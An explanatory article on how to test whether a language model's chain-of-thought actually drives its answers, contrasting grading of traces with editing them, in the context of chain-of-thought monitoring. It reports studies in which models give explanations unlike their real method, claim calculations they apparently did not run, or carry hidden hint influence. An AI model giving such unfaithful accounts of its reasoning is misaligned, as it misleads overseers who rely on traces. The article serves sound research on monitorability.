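# Changing reasoning traces versus grading them: what each shows about how a language model reaches its answer

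## What a reasoning trace is, and two ways to test one

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model generates between a question and its final answer. Given the question "What is 2 + 3 + 10?", a model might write "2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 10 = 15" and then answer 15. These steps sometimes explain how the model reached 15, as most readers will assume, but sometimes the model would have answered 15 whatever the trace contained.

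The difference matters because people now read traces to debug, audit and monitor models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly use one language model to watch another during a task, reviewing its actions, its chain of thought or both. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitoring as a core part of the company's safety cases (its arguments that a system is acceptably safe) and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their traces.

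### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. This loop produces both the trace and the answer. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) represents the whole response as one sequence, z₁, …, z_L, y₁, …, y_M, where the z tokens are the trace and the y tokens are the answer. The probabilities for each token depend on the question and on every token before it.

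For a fixed question and trace, the model has some probability of giving each possible final answer, and together these probabilities are the answer distribution. A researcher can estimate this distribution by sampling many answers and counting how often each appears, or read it from the model's output probabilities if the developer exposes them. A single answer gives much less information, since the model may answer 15 on one draw and 14 on the next, even with the same question and trace.

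Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word, so whatever has to survive the reset must go on the board. In symbols, S₀ is the user's input and S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k), where M is the model and ⊕ means adding one token to the end. Nothing else carries over from one run to the next. (Real systems do store some internal values to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the text.)

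This explains why traces help. One run of the model can do only a limited amount of work, and the text lets later runs build on what earlier runs produced. It also explains why a trace may leave out most of the work. The person at the whiteboard might do several sums in their head and write down only the last result. Levy and colleagues make the same point with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs all the earlier numbers to compute 42, but a reader who saw only "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" couldn't be sure of the formula. Another program could compute two numbers per run and write down only the second.

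Levy and colleagues conclude, partly from earlier experiments, that traces are not faithful explanations of the computation. The whiteboard and the Catalan numbers support only the weaker claim that a trace can serve its purpose without faithfully explaining the computation.

### Why coming first is not enough

A model produces its trace before its answer, and the trace is part of its input when it answers. But as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) put it in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one." The question is still in the text too, so the model can draw on the trace, the question, or both. The notation p(answer | question, trace) shows only that the trace is among the inputs, and the probability could be the same whatever trace someone inserts. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut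 from prompt to answer, in which the trace can look sufficient and correlate strongly with the answer while the model answers from the prompt.

Models do use such shortcuts, at least for small sums. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. A model that can do this doesn't need a written trace for the same sum, though it could easily produce one. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. It gave this explanation after the answer, so it wasn't a trace, but it shows how readily a model can produce a textbook derivation that differs from its own method.

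*Post-Reasoning* (2026) instructs models to state the answer first and justify it second, so the justification cannot have influenced the answer. But "2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 10 = 15" looks the same whether the model wrote it before or after giving the answer, so the text alone doesn't show whether it influenced the answer.

### Four properties that come apart

Readers tend to credit a good-looking trace with several virtues at once. At least four need separating.

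- The answer is **correct** if it is the right answer to the question.
- The trace is **valid** if its steps correctly derive that right answer from the question, whether or not the model used them.
- The trace is **useful** if having it in the text raises the model's chance of answering correctly.
- The trace is **faithful** if it represents the process that produced the model's answer, whether or not that process was any good.

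The last definition follows *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, in which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Their essay predates today's reasoning models, but Lanham and colleagues adopted its wording for traces.

None of the four properties guarantees any other. Each invented case below uses the question 2 + 3 + 10 and has exactly one of the properties.

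| The model writes | It answers | What produces the answer | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = 6, 6 + 10 = 15 | 15 | A direct route from the question, which gives 15 with or without the trace | Correct answer |
| 2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 10 = 15 | 16 | A bad guess from the question, which the trace does not affect | Valid trace |
| 2 + 3 = 15, 15 + 10 = 25 | 14 | A private code that writes each running total ten too high, plus a slip when taking the ten off at the end | Useful trace |
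| 2 + 3 = 5, so the total is 5 | 5 | Adding the first two numbers and losing the third, as the model would have done with no trace | Faithful trace |

The coded trace in the third row adapts an example from Levy and colleagues, whose imaginary program adds ten to every Catalan number it writes and subtracts ten when it reads the number back. Suppose the code raises the model's chance of a correct answer from 30 to 80 percent. The trace is then useful even though this particular answer is wrong. It is not faithful, because anyone who takes the numbers at face value will misread the totals the model was using. The trace in the fourth row is faithful even though it had no influence on the answer. Lanham and colleagues allow that reasoning a model writes after its conclusion is settled can still accurately describe how it reached that conclusion.

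Strong models can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested four models on 32 mathematics questions that a baseline model had sometimes answered correctly, but only ever through flawed reasoning. The traces were flawed for 4 of GPT-5-thinking's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose the questions to provoke this failure, so the rates are a poor guide to how often it happens on ordinary mathematics problems. Newer models have since replaced all four.

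To test faithfulness, Anthropic's researchers again looked inside the model. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, they found internal features that represented the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64, which matched the trace. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. The second finding is less secure. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so it may have missed a calculation.

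Whether a model answers correctly and whether it relies on its trace may still be correlated, even though either can happen without the other. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much a model's steps and answer depend on earlier text beyond what they logically build on, and treated that extra dependence as unfaithfulness. Across mathematical and multi-hop questions (ones that chain several facts together), it had only weak or inconsistent links with whether the answer was correct. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, found a link on arithmetic tasks. They edited traces and counted how often the answer changed as it should. In their main run of 1,000 tasks, the rate was 7.4 percentage points higher among the tasks the model had originally answered correctly than among all of them. On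 some tasks, a correct answer may therefore be weak evidence that the model relied on its trace, but it is far from enough to show that the model relied on a particular trace.

### Grading a trace and changing it

There are two ways to examine a trace. One is grading, in which a person, a program or another model scores the text as it stands, usually on whether it is a good derivation. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a typical grading prompt, which tells a model to check a solution step by step for guesses, skipped steps, logical slips, arithmetic errors and misused theorems, and to name the earliest flaw. A solution with a correct final answer still counts as flawed if any earlier step is invalid or unsupported. This is a sensible test of validity, but applied to the table above, it would pass the second trace and fail the other three, including the only faithful one.

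Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can judge how convincing an explanation is, which they call plausibility, but not whether it is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary." They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking explanations go with the right outputs, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the system reached its output.

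A reader can still learn something from a trace. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a trace changed the model's probability of reaching its final answer, then asked model judges to find the steps that mattered from the text alone. Capable judges did better than a baseline that used only how common such steps are, but well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. One trace, for a geometry problem, shows the difficulty. The model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that it might have made one in the coordinates of a point. The two remarks read much alike, but the first did not change the probability of the final answer, which was correct, while the second raised it from about 52 to about 94 percent because it led the model to find a sign error.

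A tester can intervene on a trace instead of reading it, by changing it and observing what happens to the answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that when a model relies on the steps it has written, editing a step that matters should shift the answer predictably. Pan and Pan illustrate this with two rules that both give the right answer on the original task, so grading the answer cannot distinguish them. One recomputes the answer from the steps, and the other copies it from a cue elsewhere. If the tester edits a step, only the first rule's answer changes to match. In the running example, the tester might change "2 + 3 = 5" to "2 + 3 = 6" and let the model continue. If the model relies on that step, its answer should now tend towards 16.

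Changing a trace can change the answer, but not always predictably. Lanham and colleagues gave a 2023 model a question in which 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. In its original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and chose the option 7.2 percent. The researchers then replaced 24 percent with 20 percent in the trace and let the model write the rest. It calculated 6 percent, which was not an option, and chose 4.67 percent, although 7.2 is slightly closer to 6. The answer changed, so the trace evidently had some effect, but it did not change to the value the altered steps implied. A test that counts any change would not distinguish this result from one in which the answer followed the altered steps.

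An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored the trace, because the model may have noticed the planted error and corrected it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found that models recover from errors in their traces in both faithful and unfaithful ways. A model that still answers 15 after reading "2 + 3 = 6" may therefore have read the step carefully or not used it at all.

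A more basic problem than these practical ones is that an intervention measures reliance on the text, not faithfulness. The fourth trace in the table describes the model's process accurately, but editing it would change nothing, because the model would have lost the 10 anyway. The coded trace in the third row has the opposite problem. If a tester changes its first step to "2 + 3 = 16", the model will, unless it slips, continue with "16 + 10 = 26", subtract the 10 and answer 16 instead of 15. A tester who counts any change in the answer would pass the trace. Only a tester who worked out beforehand that the edited text implies 26 will see that the model is not using the numbers as a reader would.

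## What changing a trace can show that grading it cannot

The claim that a model relies on its trace is causal. It means that the model would have given a different answer if the trace had been different. Such claims are easier to follow in a diagram, where Q is the question, T is the trace, A is the answer, and an arrow means that one thing can directly affect another.

```
Q ─────→ T ─────→ A
│                 ↑
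└─────────────────┘
```

The model writes the trace (T) in response to the question (Q), so Q affects T. Both are in its input when it writes the answer (A), so both can affect A. The arrow from T to A stands for reliance on the trace, and the arrow from Q to A stands for the shortcut that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes.

A grader sees only traces that the model wrote for the question at hand, and in those runs, following the trace usually leads to the same answer as working directly from the question. For example, suppose a model is asked for 17 × 6 + 9, writes the trace "17 × 6 = 102, 102 + 9 = 111", and answers 111. It may have followed the trace or worked out the sum directly from the question, and the grader can't tell which. Grading more transcripts like this wouldn't help, because both explanations fit all of them.

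Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested whether the trace and the instruction each affect a model's answer, and sorted models by the results. If only the trace affects the answer, they call the structure a causal chain. If only the instruction does, they call it a common cause, since the instruction produces both the trace and the answer. They call it full connection if both affect the answer and isolation if neither does. To test the trace's effect, they kept the instruction and corrupted the model's steps, for example by putting in random numbers. To test the instruction's effect, they kept the trace and either reworded the instruction or added a sentence suggesting a wrong answer.

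GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model, behaved in opposite ways on two tasks. On school word problems, random numbers in the steps cut its accuracy from 74.2 to 1.8 percent, while changes to the instruction made no significant difference. On long additions, random numbers in the steps lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, but a suggested wrong answer lowered it by 55 points.

The four labels are less reliable than these numbers. Bao and colleagues drew an arrow when the change in accuracy was statistically significant, which depends partly on how many questions they asked. When they suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on 600 questions from one logic dataset, which was significant, and by 2.5 points on 204 questions from another, which was not. Their "instruction" also differs slightly from the Q of the diagram. Rewording an arithmetic problem doesn't change its numbers,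 so a model that answers directly from the numbers could show neither arrow and be labeled isolated, even though its answer comes entirely from the question.

### Setting a trace and observing it

One might expect that forcing a trace on a model would reveal something that watching the model write the same trace could not. For a model that sees only text, this is wrong. The two give the same answer distribution:

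P(A | Q = q, do(T = t)) = P(A | Q = q, T = t)

The notation do(T = t) means that a tester sets the trace to t, whatever the model would have written. To see why the two sides are equal, write the model as a pair of equations:

T = f(Q, U)
A = g(Q, T, V)

Here U and V stand for the randomness of sampling. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives one exact way to represent that randomness. The model computes a score for each possible next token, and the sampler adds independent random noise to every score and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. U is the noise for the trace tokens, V is the noise for the answer tokens, and the two are independent.

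Setting the trace to t replaces the equation T = f(q, U) with T = t, so the probability of an answer a is P(g(q, t, V) = a). When we observe the trace t instead, we keep both equations but count only the runs where f(q, U) = t, so the probability is P(g(q, t, V) = a | f(q, U) = t). U carries no information about V, so the condition makes no difference and the two probabilities are equal.

The identity is a case of a general rule that Pearl (2013) gives in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (first published in 2001). Setting all the direct causes of an outcome to certain values gives the outcome the same probabilities as observing them at those values, provided that the remaining noise is independent. The question and the trace are the only direct causes of a language model's answer. The model has no separate record of who wrote the trace, so for the same question, a pasted trace and a self-written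 one with the same words lead to the same answer probabilities.

Editing traces gives a tester pairs of question and trace that ordinary use never, or almost never, produces. Suppose the model writes "17 × 6 = 112" once in 10,000 runs. By the identity, that natural slip is as informative as a planted one, but the tester would need about 10,000 runs to see it once, and many copies to estimate an answer distribution. By editing, the tester can make a hundred copies at once. Similarly, a trace about 14 × 7 + 5 would hardly ever appear under the question 17 × 6 + 9 unless a tester put it there.

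The identity holds for the whole text, not for a single step. Runs that contain "17 × 6 = 112" may also be runs in which the model set up the problem badly, and the bad setup might cause both the slip and a wrong answer. To measure the effect of one step, a tester has to hold everything before it fixed. Pooling different questions is also unsafe. Across many questions, traces that end in 111 will go with answers of 111 even if the model never uses its traces, because the question determines both.

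An edit can also affect the answer indirectly, through what the text suggests about its writer. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) distinguishes between words that an outside expert supplies, which are evidence about what the expert knows or intends, and words that the model produces, which are its own interventions. An ordinary language model conditions on both in the same way. It might therefore treat an inserted "17 × 6 = 112" as a sign that the writer makes mistakes and become less accurate in what follows, without ever using the number 112.

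### Where the identity fails, and where it is fragile

The derivation assumes that the question and the trace contain everything that affects the answer, apart from fresh sampling noise. Withheld reasoning breaks this assumption. Suppose the developer shows readers a summary D of the hidden reasoning W, and the model never reads the summary. Then:

P(A | q, D = d) = Σ P(A | q, w) P(w | q, d)
P(A | q, do(D = d)) = Σ P(A | q, w) P(w | q)

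Both sums run over the possible hidden traces w. The summary a reader observes is a clue to the hidden reasoning, so it can predict the answer very well. But if a tester sets the summary, d drops out of the right-hand side. Changing 102 to 112 in the summary would leave the answer at 111, and the tester would learn nothing about how the model used its real trace.

The identity also fails if the system carries information forward in a form other than text, such as internal vectors that pass from one step to the next. Ordinary systems store internal values to save time, which is harmless if the software recomputes them after an edit. Otherwise, the model works from a mixture of new text and old values. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) shows that mismatched stored values can change what a model reports. Llama-3.1-70B answered a question and was then asked whether someone else had written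 the beginning of its answer. When the researchers replaced only the stored values for the user's message with values from a different prompt, the model said that someone else had, although it had written the whole answer itself.

Very unlikely traces can give misleading results even when the identity holds. A language model gives some probability to almost any string of words, so P(A | q, t) is defined even for a bizarre trace. But training has done little to shape the model's behaviour on such traces, and the model may respond to the oddness of the text rather than its content. *From Simulation to Enaction* found that a model stores an intended topic while it processes the prompt, and that text departing from this topic makes its next-token probabilities more spread out. An odd trace could therefore change the answer distribution for reasons unrelated to what the trace implies.

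*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open models could tell if their traces had been altered. Half of the traces had been. When warned of possible changes, the models were generally only modestly more than 50 percent accurate, even when the second half of the trace had been deleted. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. When told that one step had changed and asked which, the models identified a paraphrased or missing step only a few percent of the time, but an inserted irrelevant step in 42.5 to 89.5 percent of cases. Small edits that fit the rest of the trace therefore seem less likely to be noticed than irrelevant sentences. However, none of these edits inserted a wrong number, which a model can catch by redoing the calculation.

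These results may not carry over to the strongest models. The developers of proprietary frontier models don't let outsiders insert a trace, so Napa and colleagues couldn't test them. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a related skill in 14 models: telling original assistant turns from foreign replacements in conversations from existing datasets. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that it would rate a random foreign turn as more suspicious than a random original one 80 percent of the time. When the researchers just asked the models to continue a conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement, and they did so rarely, though the models may have noticed edits they didn't mention.

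### Running the test

A good test keeps the question, such as 17 × 6 + 9, and the instructions the same under several conditions, and compares the distributions of answers.

1. Start from the original trace. Cut it off after "17 × 6 = 102" and let the model finish, many times over.
2. Make a placebo edit, which changes the wording but preserves the meaning, such as "6 times 17 comes to 102". Cut the trace at the same place and let the model finish.
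3. Edit one step so that it implies a particular target answer. Changing the step to "17 × 6 = 112" implies 112 + 9 = 121. Write down the target before running anything.
4. Put in a swapped trace, which the model wrote for a different question. "14 × 7 = 98, 98 + 5 = 103" has the target 103.
5. Remove the trace and have the model answer at once.

Swapping or removing a trace changes all of it, so the fair comparison is with a run in which the model gets the complete original trace and writes only its answer.

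The tester cuts the trace after the edited step because the later steps would otherwise contradict it. For example, the trace "17 × 6 = 112, 102 + 9 = 111" no longer implies a single answer. Rewriting the last step as "112 + 9 = 121" would remove the contradiction, but the model could then copy 121 from the end without using the edited step. Cutting avoids both problems, but it also lets the model correct the error.

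An altered step should lead to an answer the model can give. In the television question from Lanham and colleagues, the altered step implied 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, so the model couldn't follow it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided this by building the target answers into their task. They gave models chains of invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y", two to six links long. For each link, they prepared an alternative that led, through other facts in the prompt, to a different final answer. A program then worked out all the original and alternative answers from the prompt text, and all 1,000 checks passed.

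Many such tests keep only questions that the model first answered correctly, which introduces a bias. Many also record only the answer the model considers most likely in each condition. An edit that cut the probability of 111 from 0.95 to 0.55 would then go undetected, because 111 would still be the most likely answer. Repeated sampling detects such shifts. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) sampled 100 responses per question and condition from three open models, for 45,000 in all. It measured how many responses contained an expected element, and treated a large fall in that share after the researchers injected text into the trace as evidence that the text had influenced the output.

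Two numbers summarise the result. Total variation distance measures how far the whole answer distribution has moved. If P is the distribution with the original trace and P′ the distribution after the edit, then

d(P, P′) = ½ Σ |P(a) − P′(a)|

with the sum over all answers a. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The flip-to-target rate is the share of interventions after which the model gives the target answer. Only this number shows whether the answers moved in the direction the text implies. If the model sometimes gives the target anyway, the tester should compare the rate with how often the target appears after a placebo edit.

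Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common measure, is awkward here because it depends on the logarithm of very small probabilities. Suppose an edit raises the probability of 121 to 0.85. If the probability was one in a thousand before the edit, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 5.5 (in natural-log units). If it was one in a million, the divergence is about 11.4, although the model's behavior changes by practically the same amount. The total variation distance is 0.85 in both cases. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* found that, on a code-repair model, a KL-based measure of the direct route varied strongly and erratically with how certain the model was of its answer.

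The placebo edit provides a noise floor. A model may answer a little differently after any rewording, and two batches of samples will differ by chance even without one. The distance between the original's answers and the placebo's includes both effects, so the distance for a real edit must be clearly larger to count as evidence that the edited content mattered. Several placebos are better than one, because a single placebo may happen to change the answers unusually little. Tests on internal values need a similar control. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaced values at the positions of the trace and compared the damage with the average damage from replacing the same number of random positions elsewhere, over several draws.

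### Three models with the same grade

Suppose three invented models, R, S and C, write the same correct trace for 17 × 6 + 9. A grader would give all three the same mark. Given that trace, each model answers 111 with probability 0.95, and for simplicity none of them answers 121. All other wrong answers are treated as one category. The tester then changes "17 × 6 = 102" to "17 × 6 = 112" and lets each model continue.

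| Model and trace | 111 | 121 (target) | Other | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, S or C, original trace | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | |
| R, edited trace | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| S, edited trace | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| C, edited trace | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

For R, the probability of 111 falls by 0.85, the probability of 121 rises by 0.85, and the rest does not change, so the distance is ½ (0.85 + 0.85 + 0) = 0.85. For S, the distance is ½ (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 0.03.

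A tester would have to estimate these probabilities from samples. The standard error of an estimated probability p from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.022 for p = 0.95 and n = 100. The drop from 0.95 to 0.93 in S is smaller than that, so 100 samples couldn't establish it. The estimated distance can't be negative, so chance differences don't average out to zero. Two batches of 100 samples from the original distribution would differ by about 0.025 on average. The distance of 0.03 for S is therefore about what noise alone would produce, while the 0.85 for R is far larger.

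The simplest explanation for R's change to 121 is that it read 112 in the trace and added 9. A model that ignored the trace would be unlikely to produce 121, and a model that was merely confused would give varied answers.

The lack of change in S's and C's answers has several possible explanations. S computes the sum from the question without using the trace. C reads the step, corrects 17 × 6 from 112 to 102, and continues from there. C may depend on its trace as heavily as R does, but the test can't distinguish it from S. Reading the continuations helps if C writes something like "wait, that should be 102", but a model can also use the right number without comment. A third possibility is overdetermination, in which the trace and the direct route are each enough to produce 111, so blocking one doesn't change the answer.

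*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) shows how easy it is to read too much into an unchanged answer. Khanzadeh reversed the logic of one reasoning step in an agent based on GPT-4o, let the agent regenerate the later steps, and scored the new answer's similarity to the original. In 30 audited traces, about 77 percent of the answers stayed much the same, and Khanzadeh concludes that the intermediate steps were non-essential. But the paper also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in later steps and returned to its original view, which shows that it had read the altered step. In one case, Khanzadeh forced a premise denying human-caused climate change into the agent's reasoning and it still gave its usual answer, which either S or C could do.

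### Sufficiency and necessity

"Does the trace matter?" can mean "is the trace enough to produce the answer?" or "does the model need it?" Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define both as probabilities. Let y be the correct answer. The sufficiency of a trace t is

PS = P(A = y under do(T = t) | the model used another trace and answered wrongly)

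In words, given a run that went wrong, this is the probability that t would have put it right. The necessity of step k is

PN = P(A ≠ y under do(step k = altered step) | the model used t and answered y)

with the earlier steps held fixed and the later ones regenerated. Given a run that went right, this is the probability that altering the step would have spoiled it. Yu and colleagues want to find steps that they can cut without losing accuracy, so they define everything by the correct answer. To study reliance, it makes more sense to let y be whatever the model answered, right or wrong.

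Both definitions depend on what would have happened in a particular run, which experiments can't fully determine. As Ravfogel and colleagues stress, an intervention produces new samples from an altered system, whereas a counterfactual concerns the same run with the same random noise. R, for example, answers 111 in 95 percent of original runs and something other than 111 in 90 percent of edited runs. So between 85 and 90 percent of noise draws must give 111 before the edit and something else after it. Dividing by 0.95 puts the necessity of the step between about 0.89 and 0.95. More samples won't narrow that range, because they don't show which original and edited outcomes come from the same noise. Ravfogel and colleagues can calculate a single value because they assume a specific noise mechanism.

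Yu and colleagues start from traces that always lead to the correct answer, y. The probability that a step is both sufficient and necessary then reduces to 1 − P(A = y | do(altered trace)), which a tester can estimate by letting a model continue from the altered step k times and counting how often it reaches y. Yu and colleagues replace that count with scores from a validation model, which also judges whether the new reasoning is coherent. Their estimate therefore mixes an intervention with a grade. If the model reached y through incoherent steps, a low score could make the original step look necessary when it wasn't.

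*Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses the same words differently. It calls a trace sufficient if someone who sees only the trace can predict the answer with little uncertainty, as measured with a separate reference model. A trace is complete if the question adds almost nothing to that prediction, and necessary if perturbing the trace changes the answer. In the worked example, S's trace is sufficient in this sense because it ends in 111, but it isn't necessary. The researchers say that necessity "cannot be read off transcripts alone". The identity explains why, since the transcripts almost never contain the trace that would distinguish S from R.

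### Direct and mediated effects

Another approach is to change the question and ask how much of the effect passes through the trace. Let q be a question and q′ a version with a change, such as a hint that the answer is B. Let t and t′ be the traces that the model writes for q and q′. Write p(q, t) for the probability that the model answers B given question q and trace t. Then:

- total effect = p(q′, t′) − p(q, t)
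- direct effect = p(q′, t) − p(q, t)
- mediated effect = p(q, t′) − p(q, t)

The tester measures the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the trace from the plain question, and the mediated effect by leaving out the hint but inserting the trace that the hint produced. The tester then averages each effect over many questions and sampled traces.

These are Pearl's "natural" effects. He also defines a "controlled" direct effect, for which the experimenter sets the intermediate variable to a chosen value. Natural effects are hard to measure in patients. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them. To find the drug's natural direct effect, an experimenter would have to give it to patients while making each of them take exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug, which requires observing the same person both with and without it.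 This is easy with a language model, because the tester can save the trace from one run and paste it into another.

The direct and mediated effects needn't add up to the total. Suppose p(q, t) = 0.05, p(q′, t) = 0.10, p(q, t′) = 0.15 and p(q′, t′) = 0.80. The direct effect is 0.05 and the mediated effect is 0.10, but the total is 0.75. Most of the influence appears only when the hint and the altered trace are both present, perhaps because the trace raises a doubt that the hint settles. According to Pearl's equation, the total effect of going from q to q′ always equals the mediated effect of that change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse direct effect is 0.15 − 0.80 = −0.65, and 0.10 + 0.65 = 0.75. Reporting a "share of the effect that goes through the trace" makes sense only if the interaction between the hint and the trace is small.

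Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied these formulas to traces that didn't mention the hint behind them. They told three small models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. On all three question sets, putting the resulting trace under the question without the hint changed the probability of that option by a statistically significant amount. For gemma-3-4b-it, the direct effect was larger on two of the sets, while for Llama-3-8B-Instruct the mediated effect was larger on two. A trace can thus carry a hint's influence without mentioning it, though the judge model used to find mentions of the hint detected only 31 percent of them, so some of these traces may have mentioned it.

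Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, changed the question as well as the trace, for instance from whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan to whether he is similar to Neptune. On school mathematics, ChatGPT's accuracy fell 56.3 points when they swapped the trace and 1.0 when they swapped the question, while GPT-4's fell 21.0 and 30.0 points, respectively. Both models are now old. A drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the model moved to the answer the new trace implied.

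A prompt's direct effects can appear well before the final answer. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, held a whole response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities at every position with and without a suggestion in the prompt that the author of a moral dilemma was in the wrong. Since the response so far was identical in both runs, any difference at a given position had to come from the prompt. A tester who looks only at the answer would miss this influence on the wording of the trace.

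Holding a variable fixed can also hide an effect. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long passage of thinking, then a shorter set of steps, then the answer. On addition problems, randomising the thinking while keeping the later steps reduced accuracy from 99.6 to 99.4 percent. Randomising the later steps while keeping the thinking reduced it to 27.8 percent. The model had written the later steps after its original thinking, so keeping them blocked any effect that randomising the thinking could have had through those steps. The first test therefore measured only the direct effect of the thinking on the answer, and the small drop doesn't show that the thinking has no effect.

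### What each test can support

The table orders claims about a trace by how much they imply about the process behind the answer. Each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The trace is valid | Grading | Whether the model used any of it |
| The trace as a whole matters | Removing or swapping the trace | Which parts matter |
| This step's content matters | Editing the step towards a target, with a placebo edit for comparison | Where inside the model the content travels |
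| This step's internal representation carries it | Activation patching at the step | Whether an ordinary run depends on the same route |
| The same route operates in the unedited run | Blocking the suspected route in the original run, and checking for others | Backup routes that take over when one is blocked |

None of the tests further down the table bears on validity, but the other claims mostly build on one another. If editing a step reliably moves the answer to the target, the trace as a whole matters, at least once the edit is in place. The trace can also matter when editing a step doesn't move the answer this way, since removing the trace could hurt the model simply by leaving it less text in which to compute.

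A text edit reveals little about internal representations because the model can still read the altered words. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane point out that a model may change its answer because it rereads a transcript that is now inconsistent. In activation patching, the tester leaves the words unchanged and replaces the model's internal values at the step with values from another run, in which the step had different content. If the answer then moves to the target, those values carried the content. On the same questions, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found that text edits moved more answers to the target than patches did, and they recommend treating the result of a text edit as an upper bound.

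Even a successful patch shows what the model does after someone has interfered with it. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 6 + 9 directly, compares the result with its trace, and uses the trace's result whenever the two disagree. After the edit it answers 121, just as R does. In the ordinary run the two agree, and the direct calculation would have given 111 without the trace. To establish that, a tester has to work on the original run. Im and colleagues took a step toward this by training an add-on module to find positions in the text that seemed to carry the influence of the suggestion. They treated the findings as hypotheses and tested them by patching the original model without the module. If such a patch removes an influence present in the unpatched run, that is good evidence that the influence passed through those positions. If the patch changes nothing, the influence may still have passed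 through them, because another route may have taken over after the patch.

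## Grading traces: step checkers, model judges and hint tests

Grading needs only the text of a trace, so people can do it even when they can't edit the model's reasoning or look inside the model. The grader may be a person, a trained scorer, a formal checker or a prompted model.

Human annotators read a solution line by line and mark each step right or wrong. This is slow and expensive, so developers often use the labels to train a step scorer, also called a process reward model, which scores the latest step of a partial solution. Some scorers need no human labels. Du and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues in which a second model finishes the solution eight times from each step, and each step is scored by how much it improves the results.

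A formal checker is a program that applies fixed rules, such as those of arithmetic or a proof language. Its verdicts are the most reliable, but it can only check steps written in the right format. If someone first translates an English solution into a proof language, the verdict applies to the translation. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given written grading instructions. It can grade any text, but its verdicts depend on the instructions and the model used.

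These graders can disagree about the same step. In the trace "17 × 6 = 112, 112 + 9 = 121", a formal checker rejects the first step and accepts the second, since 112 + 9 is 121. A scorer that predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer should give both steps low marks. But if the model usually corrects such errors, even the false first step should get a good mark.

### How well graders find the steps that matter

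The study by Du and colleagues tests step-level grading by comparing judges' picks with each step's measured effect on the final answer. They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, had small Qwen3 models write ten solutions to each, and estimated the effects from 50 completions after every step. They called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 0.1. Only 1.8 percent of steps in the main test set met this criterion.

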